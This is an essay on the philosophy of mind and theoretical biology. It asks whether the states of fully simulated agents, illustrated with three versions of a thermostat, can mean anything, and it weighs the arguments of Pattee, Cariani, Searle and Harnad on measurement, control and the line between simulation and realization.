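# Can simulated agents have genuine semantics? Measurement, control and learning inside simulations

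## What is a simulated agent, and what would it take for its states to mean something?

A simulated agent is a part of a computer program that people treat as something that senses and acts. Examples include video game characters, virtual robots that learn to walk, and software creatures in models of evolution. The agent's surroundings are also part of the program. For a virtual robot, the program calculates the floor under it, the light on its camera and the swing of its legs, and updates these at each time step from their previous values. A programmer has labelled one of the program's numbers "obstacle ahead" or "battery low".

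People disagree about whether that number is about anything. A fuel gauge's reading is about the petrol in the tank, at least in the sense that the petrol moves the needle. The number in the program may be about something in the same way, or it may only be a number with a label. Philosophers and theoretical biologists began the dispute, but it is now also a practical question, because engineers train many control programs in simulation before connecting them to cameras and motors.

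### Syntax and semantics

Suppose a clerk counting sheep on a farm adds 17 and 5 and writes down 22. He follows rules about numerals: 7 and 5 make 12, write the 2, carry the 1. Such rules are the syntax of a system, and they determine which symbols or states follow which, whatever the symbols stand for. Semantics is the relation between a system's states and what those states are about, in this case between the 22 and the sheep. The arithmetic is the same for sheep, coins and degrees, so nobody could tell from the arithmetic alone that the 22 stands for sheep. The neuroscientist Peter Cariani (2001), in *Symbols and dynamics in the brain*, credits the philosopher Charles Morris with first explicitly separating syntax from semantics, and both from pragmatics, which concerns the purposes of whoever uses the symbols.

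The clerk's numerals are about sheep because he and his readers take them that way. If a buyer of the farm mistakes the column for a record of wool sacks, then for him it is about wool, and nothing on the page shows otherwise. This is assigned meaning, which a user gives to a system and can take away. Intrinsic meaning would belong to the system whether or not anyone interpreted it. The usual example is a person's belief. The clerk's belief that a sheep is missing is about the sheep even if nobody else interprets it. The fuel gauge is harder to classify. Somebody chose to paint an "E" on the dial, but the needle drops with the petrol level whatever anybody thinks it means. Much of the argument about simulated agents is over whether that kind of dependence is enough for intrinsic meaning.

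The case for assigned meaning looks strong for computer programs. The philosopher John Searle writes, in a passage reproduced in MIT course notes, that a program's symbols "can stand for anything the programmer or user wants". Someone can turn a spreadsheet that tracks a flock into one that tracks an epidemic by retyping the column headings. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of what could connect such symbols to a subject without a user's help. The philosopher Evan Thompson (2012) finds a more basic problem: something must also determine which symbols a physical machine is running, since a voltage in a chip is not inherently a 1. People arguing about simulated agents mostly set that problem aside. They accept that the computer runs the program its engineers think it runs, and ask what the program's states are about.

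Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, argues that running a program is not by itself enough for understanding. He imagines a person who knows no Chinese carrying out a computer program by hand. The person sits in a room, receives slips of paper covered in Chinese characters, looks up the shapes in a rule book, and passes back other shapes as the book directs. If the rules are good enough, readers outside think a native speaker wrote the replies. The person has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, but still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Ten years later, Searle rested the argument on what he called a simple logical truth, that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor sufficient for it. SIUE's *Searle*, a university teaching outline, explains that this is because the same syntactic system can be interpreted in endlessly many ways.

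That reason shows that rules for shuffling symbols do not determine what the symbols are about, but it does not show what does. Searle held that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, the philosopher's word for a state's being about something. The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee and, after him, Cariani looked instead to measurement, in which something outside a device sets one of its internal states, and to control, in which an internal state changes something outside. For Cariani, computations link symbols only to other symbols, while measuring devices link them to states of the world. A machine could have such links to the world without having a mind. This is therefore a thin semantics, which involves no understanding or consciousness, and objections to Searle's claims about brains do not affect it.

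### Simulation and realization

A simulation is a computer process whose states someone maps onto the states of another system, real or imagined. In a weather model, a number in memory stands for the air pressure over Lisbon because meteorologists set the model up that way. A realization is a physical system that performs a function itself. Pattee made this distinction in a 1989 paper that the complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha (2026) quotes at length in *the logical mechanisms of life*. Pattee wrote that simulations symbolically stand for something else, whereas realizations are "literal, material models that implement functions". He concluded that the accuracy of a simulation need not be related to how well a realization works. For example, a folded paper dart flies even though it is a poor likeness of an airliner, while a flawless simulation of the airliner does not fly.

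Pattee therefore concludes that no amount of added detail turns a simulation into the thing it simulates. In another passage from the same period, he wrote that "we are not warmed by the simulation of thermal motions" (quoted in Joost Rekveld's *that which moves does not move by counting*).

But heat is the easiest case for him. A simulated pocket calculator gets its sums right, so it really does add, and a simulated chess player really does play chess. When a function consists in turning some symbols into others, a simulation of it can also perform it. We therefore can't conclude anything about meaning from the example of heat until someone shows that meaning is more like heat than like addition.

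Boids, a program in which simple moving figures on a screen form flocks, is one of the disputed cases in between. The computer scientist Christopher Langton, who named the field of artificial life, accepted that the figures are nothing like birds, but claimed that their flocking and that of birds are two instances of the same phenomenon. Rocha objects that this claim presupposes a theory of what flocking is, and that the programmers designed Boids to fit that theory. The objection seems a good reason not to treat Boids as evidence about birds, but a weaker reason to deny that the figures are flocking, if flocking is only a pattern of relative movement.

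### One thermostat in three versions

A thermostat is about the simplest device that people describe as registering something. Suppose it has two internal states, "too cold" and "warm enough". It enters "too cold" when its reading drops below 19 degrees, enters "warm enough" when the reading rises above 21, and otherwise stays in its current state. The heater runs while the state is "too cold".

Version A hangs on the wall of a physical room. As the air cools, a strip of two metals bends until it closes an electrical contact. Current then reaches the heater, the room warms, and the strip bends back.

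Version B is a program that contains both the thermostat and the room. The room is one number. At each step the program subtracts a tenth of the difference between that number and an outdoor temperature of 9 degrees, adds 2 if the heater is on, and applies the thermostat's rule to the result. Starting from 20 with the heater off, the readings run 18.9, 19.9, 20.8, 21.6, 20.4, 19.2, 18.2. The thermostat is in "too cold" for three steps, "warm enough" for three, then "too cold" again. This thermostat is a fully simulated device, meaning that the simulation containing it computes all its inputs, and its outputs change only that simulation.

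Version C uses exactly the same thermostat rule as version B, but without the simulated room. The input number now comes from a physical thermometer, and the output switches a physical heater.

| Version | The thermostat | Where its reading comes from | What its output changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Metal strip and contact | Air in a physical room | A physical heater |
| B | Lines of code | A number that the same program computes | Another number in that program |
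| C | The same lines of code | A physical thermometer | A physical heater |

If the physical room loses and gains heat at the rates written into B, all three thermostats pass through the same sequence of internal states. B and C also share their code. Any difference in meaning between them is therefore not due to syntax.

Most people would agree that "too cold" in A has something to do with the temperature of a room. The label seems just as natural in B, but it is harder to say what is too cold. B's thermostat enters "too cold" on schedule even in a hot server room, so the label does not describe the air around the computer. Nothing in the program requires the number to be a temperature, either. The same arithmetic describes water in a tank that drains through a narrow pipe 9 centimetres above the floor while a pump tops it up, and a programmer could change the labels to "too low" and "high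 enough" without changing any other line. If the states of A were relabelled, its strip would still bend with the temperature of the air.

One natural reply is that "too cold" in B is about the simulated room. Whether that reply works depends partly on what sort of thing a simulated room is. *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life* (Olson, 1997) asks a similar question about the living organisms that some researchers claimed to have created inside computers. The philosopher Eric Olson argued that these could not be abstract patterns of information, because organisms grow, feed and die, and patterns do not change. If they were physical things inside the machine, they would have to consist of bits of metal and silicon bound together by electronic activity. Strange as this sounds, Olson judged it the most defensible view. He also considered the idea that the organisms inhabit a world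 of their own, with its own laws and no location in our space.

Olson was writing about life, but the same choice arises for a simulated thermostat. If the thermostat is a pattern, it cannot switch from "warm enough" to "too cold", just as a pattern cannot die. If it is a scatter of electric charges in a memory chip, it is as real as a thermostat on a wall, but its surroundings are other charges at the temperature of the chip. It has a cold room around it only on the third view. We have to say which of these B's thermostat is before we can decide whether it responds to something outside itself.

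### Where the argument came from

Pattee (1926–2026) trained as a physicist and taught at the State University of New York at Binghamton. In *The Physics of Symbols* (2001), he traces his life's work to a question he met in eighth grade, around 1939, in a book by the statistician Karl Pearson. The question was what distinguishes the living from the lifeless if physics describes both as particles in motion. Pattee's answer relied on symbols. A cell carries a description of itself in its genes and builds its body from that description, so biologists need to explain how a molecule can stand for something. In the 1960s he tried computer models in which chains of simulated molecules organized and copied themselves, and found that their capacity to evolve was very limited. Cariani applied these ideas to machines in his Binghamton dissertation, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions*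 (1989). He drew on Pattee, on another theoretical biologist, Robert Rosen, and on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. He separates computation from measurement and control, and argues that purely computational methods can only rearrange existing basic symbols, not produce new ones.

Meanwhile, the opposite view had gained supporters. In September 1987, more than a hundred scientists and technicians met at Los Alamos to found the science of artificial life (Levy 1992). Langton, who organized the meeting, had already written that he hoped to build computer models that would count as living things, not just models. Harnad objected that such creations are no more alive than "a virtual furnace is hot" (quoted in Olson).

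Pattee's position is more complicated than his remark about warmth suggests. The philosopher Mark Bedau lists Pattee's 1989 paper among those that ridicule the idea of a living simulation, while Olson lists it among those that give the idea guarded support. Rocha, a former student of Pattee's, reports a position that could support either reading. Pattee denied that a simulation becomes a realization by getting better, but he proposed that artificial organisms might count as realizations if they emerged within their environment and could perform measurements on it. On Rocha's account, that environment could be artificial or natural. If an artificial environment is sufficient, even version B could qualify, depending on what counts as a measurement.

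So far the question has been what, if anything, the states of a device like B are about. A second question arises when the device learns. Suppose that B's thermostat has no fixed thresholds and finds its own by trial and error in the simulated room, and that an engineer then connects it to the thermometer and heater of version C. Engineers call this sim-to-real transfer. The learned thresholds suit a room that loses exactly a tenth of the temperature difference at every step, and the thermostat has never received a reading from a thermometer that sticks. Perhaps its "too cold" state acquires a meaning when the engineer connects it, but the thermostat has so far fitted that state only to a room that somebody programmed.

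## What do measurement and control do that computation does not?

Connecting a thermostat program to a thermometer changes the input to the program's rule but not the rule itself. The program's next state now depends on the temperature of the air in a room. Pattee and Cariani base their account of meaning on that dependence. To state it exactly, let d be the state of a device and w the state of the world outside it, and let d′ and w′ be the same states one step later.

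In a computation, the next state depends only on the present one:

d′ = f(d)

The clerk's arithmetic is like this. Once 17 and 5 are on the page, the rules lead to 22 whatever the sheep are doing.

In a measurement, the world comes in as well:

d′ = f(d, m(w))

The function m sorts the states of the world into a few outcomes. The air in a room can be in countless states, but for the metal-strip thermostat, version A, m has only three outcomes: below 19 degrees, from 19 to 21, and above 21. A change from 15 degrees to 16 makes no difference to the thermostat, and neither does a smell of paint. The rule f combines the outcome with the thermostat's present state, which matters only in the middle case.

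Control runs the other way:

w′ = g(w, a(d))

Here a maps the device's state to an action, and g gives the world's response. For the thermostat, a is 1 when the state is "too cold" and 0 when it is "warm enough". If the physical room behaves like the programmed room of version B, then w′ = w − 0.1(w − 9) + 2a. A room at 18.9 degrees warms to 19.9 with the heater on and cools to 17.9 with it off.

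Pattee calls measurement and control inverse processes. Measurement transforms physical states into symbols in memory, and control transforms symbols in memory into physical states. The two run in opposite directions, but they are not mathematical inverses. Since m assigns many temperatures to the same symbol, the exact temperature can't be recovered from "too cold", and switching on the heater does not undo the reading. Cariani (1998) points out that the two can work together, as when a small child pokes an object to see whether it moves and learns something that looking would not have revealed.

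### Why a calculation needs a reading to start from

A device can sometimes calculate what a reading would be instead of taking one. If a thermostat has the equation for a room that starts at 20 degrees with the heater off, it can calculate that the room will be at 18.9 degrees one step later, switch on the heater, and continue for hours without a thermometer. But someone must first measure the starting temperature, and the calculations go wrong as soon as somebody opens a window. If that doubles the heat loss, the room drops to 17.8 degrees while the device still calculates 18.9.

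Physicists separate the laws used in such a prediction from the initial conditions. Pattee reports that the physicist Eugene Wigner thought Newton's separation of the two was a greater discovery than his laws. According to Pattee, a law compresses an enormous number of events into one formula, while initial conditions have no shorter description than the records themselves. The law of cooling does not imply that the room was at 20 degrees at noon, so someone has to measure it, just as someone has to count the sheep in the field because arithmetic does not imply their number.

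### Von Neumann's argument about instruments

One might object that a thermometer is also a physical object, so the laws should cover it along with the room. The mathematician John von Neumann answered this objection in his book on the foundations of quantum mechanics, and Pattee adopts his answer. In our example, the observed system S is the air and the measuring instrument M is the metal strip.

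We can also describe the strip with physics. Its two metals shrink at different rates as they cool, so it curves, and we can write equations for the air (S) and the strip (M) together. To make predictions with those equations, we need the starting state of both, but we can no longer use the strip to measure it, because the strip is now part of the system we are trying to predict. We need a second instrument, M′, to measure S and M together. If we include M′ in the equations too, we need a third instrument.

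Pattee is mainly concerned with the first step of this regress. In the combined description, a strip bends and a contact closes, but nothing marks the closing as the result of a measurement. A strip that has rusted solid obeys the laws of physics just as well as one that works, so the equations do not distinguish a reading from a misreading. Pattee concludes that the laws can describe an instrument correctly and completely without describing its function as an instrument. Likewise, he writes that if we treat the room and its controls as one system, "the control function simply disappears into the dynamics".

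The argument doesn't depend on anything peculiar to quantum mechanics, because Pattee holds that classical laws need separate initial conditions too. But it is about descriptions. It shows that anyone who wants to speak of a result must stop treating some part of the world as merely more physics, not that being a result is something over and above the physics. A complete account of a key's shape may never mention the front door, yet the shapes of the key and the lock settle whether the key opens the lock. Pattee accepts that the irreducibility is epistemic, a matter of what we can know and describe, and that it does not imply two kinds of stuff.

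### The epistemic cut, from physicists to genes

The epistemic cut is Pattee's name for the line that we have to draw between symbols, such as a measurement record, and the physical processes they describe or control. Von Neumann thought that the position of the line was largely arbitrary, but that "the boundary must be placed somewhere" if we are to compare theory with experiment. Cariani gives an example of the line moving. A Geiger counter's clicks are sounds like any others until someone uses the counter to look for radiation. For that person the clicks are readings, and the boundary of sensing has moved outwards from the ear to the far side of the instrument.

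Pattee then applies the cut far beyond physics, arguing that it first appeared with the first living cells. In von Neumann's account, a physicist draws the cut, but no physicists existed when life began. Pattee therefore needs a physical structure that can draw it instead, and he finds it in what he calls non-integrable constraints (the textbook term is non-holonomic).

In mechanics, a constraint is anything that limits how a body can move. A bead on a circular wire obeys x² + y² = r², which permanently rules out every position off the circle. An ice skate's position and direction are given by three numbers, x, y and an angle θ. At any moment the skate can glide along its blade or pivot, but it can't slide sideways, so its velocities must satisfy ẋ sin θ = ẏ cos θ. This constraint is called nonholonomic because the equation can't be integrated into a rule about positions and angles alone.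 The skate can still reach any spot on the ice, facing any direction, by gliding and turning.

The skate's blade therefore directs the motion without removing the alternatives, which interests Pattee because a memory can then select among them. He puts latches, switches, clock escapements and enzymes in the same class as the blade. The memory's possible states must also have the same energy. Otherwise the laws of physics would favour one of them, and the memory could not hold whatever someone, or evolution, had put there.

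Genes meet that condition. Two strands of DNA with different sequences can have almost the same energy, although one may lead to a very different organism from the other. The cell copies every sequence in the same way and uses the same genetic code to translate each one into a chain of amino acids. Pattee therefore says that a new distinction arises only when the chain folds. One chain may fold into an enzyme that speeds up a particular reaction, while another folds into something useless. The folded enzyme can still change shape as it works, so it can act on the chemistry around it as a non-integrable constraint. The cell thus uses symbols that behave alike under physical laws to control the rate of a reaction.

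All this happens only inside a cell whose existing proteins build the new ones. Pattee calls this circular arrangement semantic closure, and he calls its origin a mystery. In *Closing the Loop*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2024) adopt most of his account but concede that there is still no general model of how such an arrangement arose.

Non-integrable constraints also can't be used to distinguish measurement from computation, because computers are full of them, in the form of switches and gates. Pattee describes the programmable computer as an extreme case of control by such constraints, and he claims only that they are necessary for measurement. Physics doesn't provide a criterion for when a measurement is complete, either. Pattee (1992) writes in *The Measurement Problem in Physics, Computation, and Brain Theories* that this appears to be a matter of arbitrary choice. Deciding whether a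 particular device measures anything, and at which point, therefore requires some other criterion.

### Cariani's transition test

Cariani's sign is the pattern in which a device's states follow one another. He takes the idea from Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, who defined a "determinate machine" in 1956. The online summary *Ashby Ch 3 — The Determinate Machine* gives the definition as anything that behaves like a closed, single-valued transformation. "Closed" means that every state on the list leads to a state on the list, and "single-valued" means that each state has only one successor. In one example, beads held on springs in an iron frame pass through the same states in the same order whenever they are released from the same position. Such systems are also called state-determined. The definition describes a way of behaving, and whether a system meets it depends on which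 variables someone has chosen to track.

In the abstract of *The functional organization of self-constructing observer-actors*, Cariani uses Ashby's criterion to distinguish measurement from computation. An observer lists the states of a device, watches it and records which state follows which. A transition is a computation if the first state always has the same successor, and a measurement if that state has several successors and outside events determine which one follows. The epistemic cut then lies between the contingent transitions and the determinate ones.

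Cariani's clearest case is a scientist testing a theory, as the physicist Heinrich Hertz described it in 1894. She takes a reading, calculates from it what a second reading should be, then takes the second reading and compares it with the calculated number. Someone watching who knew the theory could predict the calculated number from the first reading, but could not predict the first reading itself.

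To try the test on thermostat A we need more than two states, so let us divide its cycle more finely and give it a single threshold of 20 degrees. Once a minute a timer puts the device into "ready". If the strip has bent far enough to close the contact, the device enters "cold", and if not, it enters "hot". "Cold" leads to "on" and "hot" leads to "off", and then the timer starts the next cycle. An observer who watched a hundred cycles might record this:

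| Present state | Next state | Count | Kind of transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ready | cold | 50 | measurement |
| ready | hot | 50 | measurement |
| cold | on | 50 | computation |
| hot | off | 50 | computation |
| on or off | ready | 100 | computation |

Cariani describes a measurement as a reduction in the observer's uncertainty. After "ready", two outcomes are equally likely, so each reading removes one bit of uncertainty. The step from "cold" to "on" removes none, because the observer already knew that "on" would follow.

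The table lists only states of the device, so it doesn't show control. To see control, the observer also has to watch the room and notice that the air warms after "on" and cools after "off".

The result also depends on how finely the observer divides the states. The earlier description of the same thermostat had only two states, "too cold" and "warm enough", and each was sometimes followed by itself and sometimes by the other, so every transition counts as a measurement under the test. That description leaves out the computation from "cold" to "on", which the thermostat still performs.

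### Where meaning and purpose come in

Each of Charles Morris's three relations has its own operation. Computations determine a device's syntax, measurements determine its semantics on the input side, and actions determine its semantics on the output side. Cariani calls what a state brings about its "action-semantics". The state "cold" has a semantic relation to the air that produced it, and the state "on" has one to the air it warms.

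Cariani pairs pragmatics with evaluation rather than control, because pragmatics concerns purposes. In an evaluation, a system compares what has happened with a goal. This resembles a measurement, except that it changes the system's structure and not just its current state. Thermostat A makes no evaluations. It heats the room below 20 degrees because its owner likes 20 degrees, and if she is cold, she has to turn the dial herself. A thermostat that recorded each time she turned the dial and adjusted its own threshold accordingly would have a pragmatic relation built in.

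Other writers use "pragmatics" differently. López-Díaz and Gershenson define it as the usefulness of symbols or their role in prompting action, which brings it closer to control, and Pattee calls the function of measurement itself pragmatic. The disagreement matters little for the thermostat, but it means that Cariani's "semantics" covers less than a reader might expect, because a state can have semantics in his sense without serving any purpose of the device's own.

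Cariani also claims that the three relations are irreducible, so syntax can never replace semantics. The formulas partly support this claim. If the next state varies with m(w) while d stays the same, no function of d alone can reproduce it. But this condition holds only when the world changes in a way the device could not have calculated from its present state. The thermostat that calculates the temperature of a sealed room needs no readings as long as the equation accurately describes the room.

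### Several successors may only be noise

Suppose the metal strip breaks and a repairer replaces it with an electronic part that closes the contact at random about half the time. "Ready" still leads to "cold" in about 50 cycles out of 100 and to "hot" in the rest. The table is the same as before, but the device no longer measures anything. Cariani's definition excludes this case because it requires the outcome to depend on an interaction between a sensor and its surroundings. But a list of the device's transitions cannot show whether the device meets this requirement.

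The observer therefore has to record the air temperature with each outcome. The air is below 20 degrees in all 50 of the working strip's "cold" cycles, but in only about 25 of the worn part's. Knowing the temperature removes the whole bit of uncertainty about the working strip's next state and none about the worn part's. For a strip that gives the wrong outcome one time in ten, it removes about 0.53 of a bit. So there seems to be no sharp line between a poor thermometer and a random one, although the test sorts transitions into just two kinds.

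Even a perfect match with the temperature does not prove that a device is measuring it. A device that ran off a concealed clock and entered "cold" every night and "hot" every day would match the weather quite well. To rule this out, the observer has to interfere, for instance by pointing a hair dryer at the device at midnight, which would affect the strip but not the clock. An unnoticed clock is a hidden variable, and hidden variables can make a fully determinate device look as if it were measuring.

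The test can also miss a measurement. During a cold week in a house with a weak heater, "ready" might lead to "cold" every time. The observer would then mistake the transition for a computation and would not discover the error until the weather warmed.

Even if the observer has done all this and is sure that the air temperature sets the state, the strip's own temperature and its curvature set it too. In normal use all three vary together, so the test does not show which of them "cold" is about. Cariani does not seem troubled by this, since he says that his framework assumes no knowledge of an objective reality beyond the measurements, and in a discussion below his abstract he explains meaning by the consequences that making a distinction has within a system. Someone who thinks that "cold" is about the air rather than the strip needs a further argument.

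## Why would a fully simulated device measure nothing?

In thermostat A, the temperature of the air moves the metal strip. In thermostat B, the program calculates the "temperature" as well as the thermostat's response to it. Here is the argument that a device like B therefore measures nothing:

1. A device's states are about things outside it only if measurement or control connects them to those things.
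2. In a full simulation, the program computes the device's "sensor value" from another of its own variables, and the device's output changes only such variables. The device and its surroundings therefore form one rule-governed system, (d′, w′) = F(d, w).
3. A system of this form contains only computation.
4. So the simulated device has syntax but no semantics, and any meaning its states seem to have comes from the programmer or the user.

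For thermostat B, F first updates the room number with the earlier equation, w′ = w − 0.1(w − 9) + 2a(d), and then applies the thermostat's rule to the result. It turns (warm enough, 20) into (too cold, 18.9), and then into (too cold, 19.9). Anyone who knows one pair can work out all the later ones by hand.

If we treat the pair as a single state D, the whole program has the form D′ = F(D), like the clerk's arithmetic. This is the reason for saying it contains only computation. But we could also describe the thermostat by itself. Its next state then depends on d and on a number outside d, which is the form of a measurement. The algebra permits both descriptions. The argument relies on the first because the program computes everything, but an observer who could see the thermostat and not the room number might prefer the second.

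### What Pattee and Cariani claimed

The four steps combine claims that Pattee and Cariani made in different places. Pattee was less committed to the third step than his remark about warmth suggests.

Pattee published two papers in 1989: "Simulations, Realizations, and Theories of Life", in the volume Langton edited after the Los Alamos meeting, and "The Measurement Problem in Artificial World Models", in the journal *BioSystems*. The remark about warmth comes from a longer passage that Rekveld copied out under the title of the second paper but with the publication details of Langton's volume. Pattee argues there that a simulation must differ from its subject in specific ways, because otherwise we could not recognize it as standing for the subject. Making a calculation of a planet's path more accurate does not set anything in motion.

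This is an argument against turning a simulation into a realization by adding detail. It doesn't mention sensors, and it leaves open whether something inside a computer can be a realization. Rocha reports that Pattee's proposal about artificial organisms that measure even allowed for artificial environments. If Pattee had thought that computed environments rule out measurement, he would probably have excluded them.

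Pattee's later papers are no more definite. Pattee (1995), in *Artificial life needs a real epistemology*, blames the controversies over artificial life on a lack of decidable criteria for epistemic cuts, including the one between simulation and realization. He says that open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new sorts of organism, requires a physical process to carry out the genetic instructions, because the speed and reliability of that process affect what evolves. But he speaks of harnessing "real or artificial physical dynamics", which could include an invented physics. In 2001 he called programs such as Tierra, in which pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory, "physics-free" models, and objected that they cannot be used to answer Pearson's question about the living and the lifeless. But a model can fail to explain life on Earth even if the states of its creatures mean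 something.

Cariani comes closer to the third step. In the abstract of *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions*, he writes that computers have "completely nonemergent behavior" because they are completely specified, digital and symbolic, whereas organisms also contain nonsymbolic analog processes. Rocha cites Cariani's later paper "Emergence and Artificial Life" (1992) for the view that computational environments do not allow the creative kind of emergence Pattee had in mind.

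Still, Cariani's main concern is novelty. A device that has so far registered only temperature would have to build a new sensor to acquire a state for humidity. That requirement doesn't determine whether the device's existing symbols are about anything. Thermostat C can't build a humidity sensor either, yet its "too cold" depends on the temperature of a physical room. The conclusion about B follows from Cariani's claim about computers only if we add the first premise, that only measurement and control provide semantics.

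### Harnad's argument from symbols

Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life*, reaches the same conclusion about simulations without a theory of measurement. He distinguishes synthetic life, a physical system with the right causal connections to the world, from virtual life, which is purely computational. He allows that synthetic life could be alive, even if it were made of very different materials from ours, but he thinks a virtual organism is only a set of symbols that we can systematically interpret as if it were alive.

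Harnad's main example is a computer model of the solar system. In principle, it could represent every property of the planets and predict their positions far into the future. He calls such a model a "symbolic oracle" because we can consult it about the planets. But the model contains no mass or gravity, and nothing in it orbits anything.

Langton once put a harder case to Harnad in a pub in Flanders. Suppose a program contained the conditions on Earth when life began, together with the right mechanisms of evolution. In time it might produce virtual mammals, virtual people, and even a virtual Langton and Harnad having the same conversation in a virtual pub. Langton asked how anyone could then deny that the virtual life was real. Harnad accepts that every property of the real pub might have a counterpart in the program, but replies that a counterpart is not the same property. Beer is wet whatever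 anyone thinks, while the corresponding number in the program counts as wetness only because we read it that way. He says the same is true of a book of sentences about the universe, and that the fact that a program's symbols change makes no difference in principle.

Searle had made a similar comparison in his 1980 paper, observing that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. Harnad later used a virtual forest fire in the same way. These comparisons have the same weakness as Pattee's remark about warmth. They apply to meaning only if meaning is more like rain, which a simulation does not produce, than like addition, which a computer still performs when it simulates it.

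Harnad's better argument concerns transducers, devices such as cameras and thermometers that turn light or heat into a signal. It starts from the Chinese room, where Searle can carry out any program by hand because a program is independent of its physical implementation. He should therefore have whatever a computer has purely by running the program. Suppose someone builds a machine that can really see, and Searle tries to do its job without seeing. He could process only the symbols that come out of the camera, but then he would be replacing only part of the machine. Or he could look at the scene himself, but then he would be seeing. So Searle's method of refuting claims about programs does not work against a transducer.

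We can try the same thing with the thermostats. A hiker in a heatwave could work through B in a notebook. She would write "too cold" for three lines and "warm enough" for the next three, exactly as the computer does. The heat around her would make no difference, because B does not depend on any temperature. To take over from C's code, she would have to read a thermometer or have someone read it for her. To take over from A, she would have to respond to the air in the room.

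On this view, a virtual robot in a virtual room also measures nothing. Its camera is code too, so the hiker could calculate the "image" along with everything else without looking at anything. A simulated sensor therefore only adds more ungrounded symbols to the system.

Harnad's physical requirements are stricter than Cariani's. In his blog reply *Vector Grounding?*, he writes that a language model "would have a shot at" grounding if it were also a robot and could learn to recognize and handle the things that a basic set of its words refers to. Its abilities would also have to come close to a person's. A model that deals only in text would go round in circles, like someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written in that language. Thermostat C has semantics in Cariani's thin sense because it has a thermometer, but it falls far short of Harnad's standard, which treats a transducer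 as only one part of what a meaningful system needs.

### The same equation describes a physical room

The main objection to the four-step argument is that it would also rule out measurement by a physical thermostat. If the physical room loses and gains heat at the rates written into B, as we assumed earlier, the equation (d′, w′) = F(d, w) also describes thermostat A and its room, where w is the air temperature and d is the state of the contact. From "warm enough" and 20 degrees, the physical system goes to "too cold" and 18.9 degrees, just as the program does. If every system of this form contains only computation, then thermostat A measures nothing either.

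That conclusion would undermine Pattee and Cariani's account of meaning, which starts from devices like A. It would also apply to people. If the laws of physics are deterministic, a person reading a thermometer and the room around her form one system whose next state depends only on its present one, so by the same reasoning nobody has ever measured anything.

Even though somebody can open a window in a physical room, we can treat the room as part of a closed system by including the window, the person who opens it, the weather outside and everything else relevant. The equation becomes extremely complicated but keeps the same form.

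Another answer, that quantum physics involves chance and so F gives only probabilities, wouldn't help much. A thermostat whose contact closes at random is not measuring the air, and a programmer could add random numbers to B too. Pattee doesn't use this answer. He writes that dynamical laws remain "syntactically deterministic" as formal descriptions even when we interpret them as probabilities.

The objection also works in the other direction. Cariani points out that we can describe a digital computer either with differential equations, like any other physical object, or as a machine that switches between states according to rules. Both the room and the computer can therefore be described either way, so the kind of description available can't be what separates a device that measures from one that doesn't.

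Von Neumann's regress also begins by describing an instrument and its object as one system. Pattee concluded from it only that the function of measurement disappears from the description, not that the instrument stops measuring. If that is right about the instrument, the same caution applies to the simulated thermostat. When we describe the thermostat and its simulated room as one system, measurement would be missing from the description whether or not any took place. The third premise is therefore mistaken by Pattee's own reasoning, because it takes the missing measurement as proof that none took place.

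So the argument fails as it stands. Its conclusion may still be true, but anyone defending it has to find a difference between A and B other than the form of the equation.

### Replies open to Pattee

Pattee could say the difference is that only the physical room requires an epistemic cut. Its temperature is not a symbol until an instrument turns it into one, so a physicist who wants a value for w has to use a thermometer. B's programmer typed in 20. The room in B has no temperature apart from that number in memory, so nobody has to measure it.

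This is a real difference, but it concerns the programmer's needs. The thermostat's rule depends only on whether the room number is below 19, above 21 or in between. Without that information, the thermostat could not keep the number near 20, however much the programmer knew. The reply therefore requires an extra premise about whose needs decide whether something is a measurement.

Pattee writes that a subject must control the construction of its measuring device to perform a measurement. A cell meets this condition because it builds its own enzymes, but thermostat A did not build its strip. If A measures the air, it does so only as the instrument of an owner who wants a warm room. But users and programmers have purposes for simulations too, so we would still need to know why an owner can give A the function of measuring while a programmer cannot give it to B.

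Pattee could also reply that physical laws are not rules that somebody wrote down. Rocha and Joslyn, in *Simulations of Evolving Embodied Semiosis*, quote his view that laws describe "those events over which organisms have no control", whereas rules are neither universal nor invariant. B's programmer can change the 0.1 to 0.3, or make the room grow warmer whenever the heater is off. The owner of the physical room could insulate the walls, but nobody can change the law that heat flows from the warm side to the cold.

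On this reply, A and its room conform to the equation, while B follows it. Searle would object that B doesn't follow it either. *Symbol Grounding* (Thompson, 1997) quotes him as saying that a mechanical computer is "not literally following any rules" and only behaves as if it were. In his view, the chip merely obeys the laws of physics, as the strip does. Thompson answers that some physical systems do have a syntax of their own. In a cell, three letters of DNA specify an amino acid without an outside interpreter, because the cell's chemistry both depends on the code and maintains it. Following Pattee, Thompson requires such a system to read and write its own messages. A computer running B doesn't meet this requirement, because a programmer wrote the program it reads.

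Even if B follows rules and the air does not, it doesn't follow that B measures nothing. Suppose an engineer puts thermostat A in a test chamber and programs the chamber's temperature to follow the equation in B. A written rule now determines the temperature, and the engineer can change that rule at will, but the strip still measures the air. The reply depends on the premise that nothing can measure surroundings whose behaviour somebody has prescribed, and the test chamber is a counterexample. Pattee could say that the chamber still obeys physical laws, but so does the computer that runs B, so we still need to explain what makes the air different from a number in memory.

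Pattee's most promising answer concerns time. The abstract of his 2001 paper describes measurement as a process in which a "rate-dependent dynamical state is coded into quiescent symbols". Suppose that A's contact sticks in the open position for an hour, with the heater off and the air at 20 degrees. If one step of the equation takes a minute, the room cools to 9.02 degrees, almost exactly the outdoor temperature. If someone instead pauses program B for an hour when the room number is 20, the number is still 20 when the program restarts. It stays unchanged in memory, just as the thermostat's own state does. By Pattee's description, A measures and B doesn't, even though the same equation applies to both.

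Thompson uses rates to question simulations of life more generally. How a cell works depends on the timing of the steps by which it copies and translates its genes, so he doubts that a purely formal model could capture a cell's organization completely. He also cites a 1977 paper in which Pattee predicted that a complete simulation of such a system would adapt more slowly and less reliably than the system itself. Harnad's argument doesn't depend on any such shortcoming, since he is willing to grant that the model is perfect.

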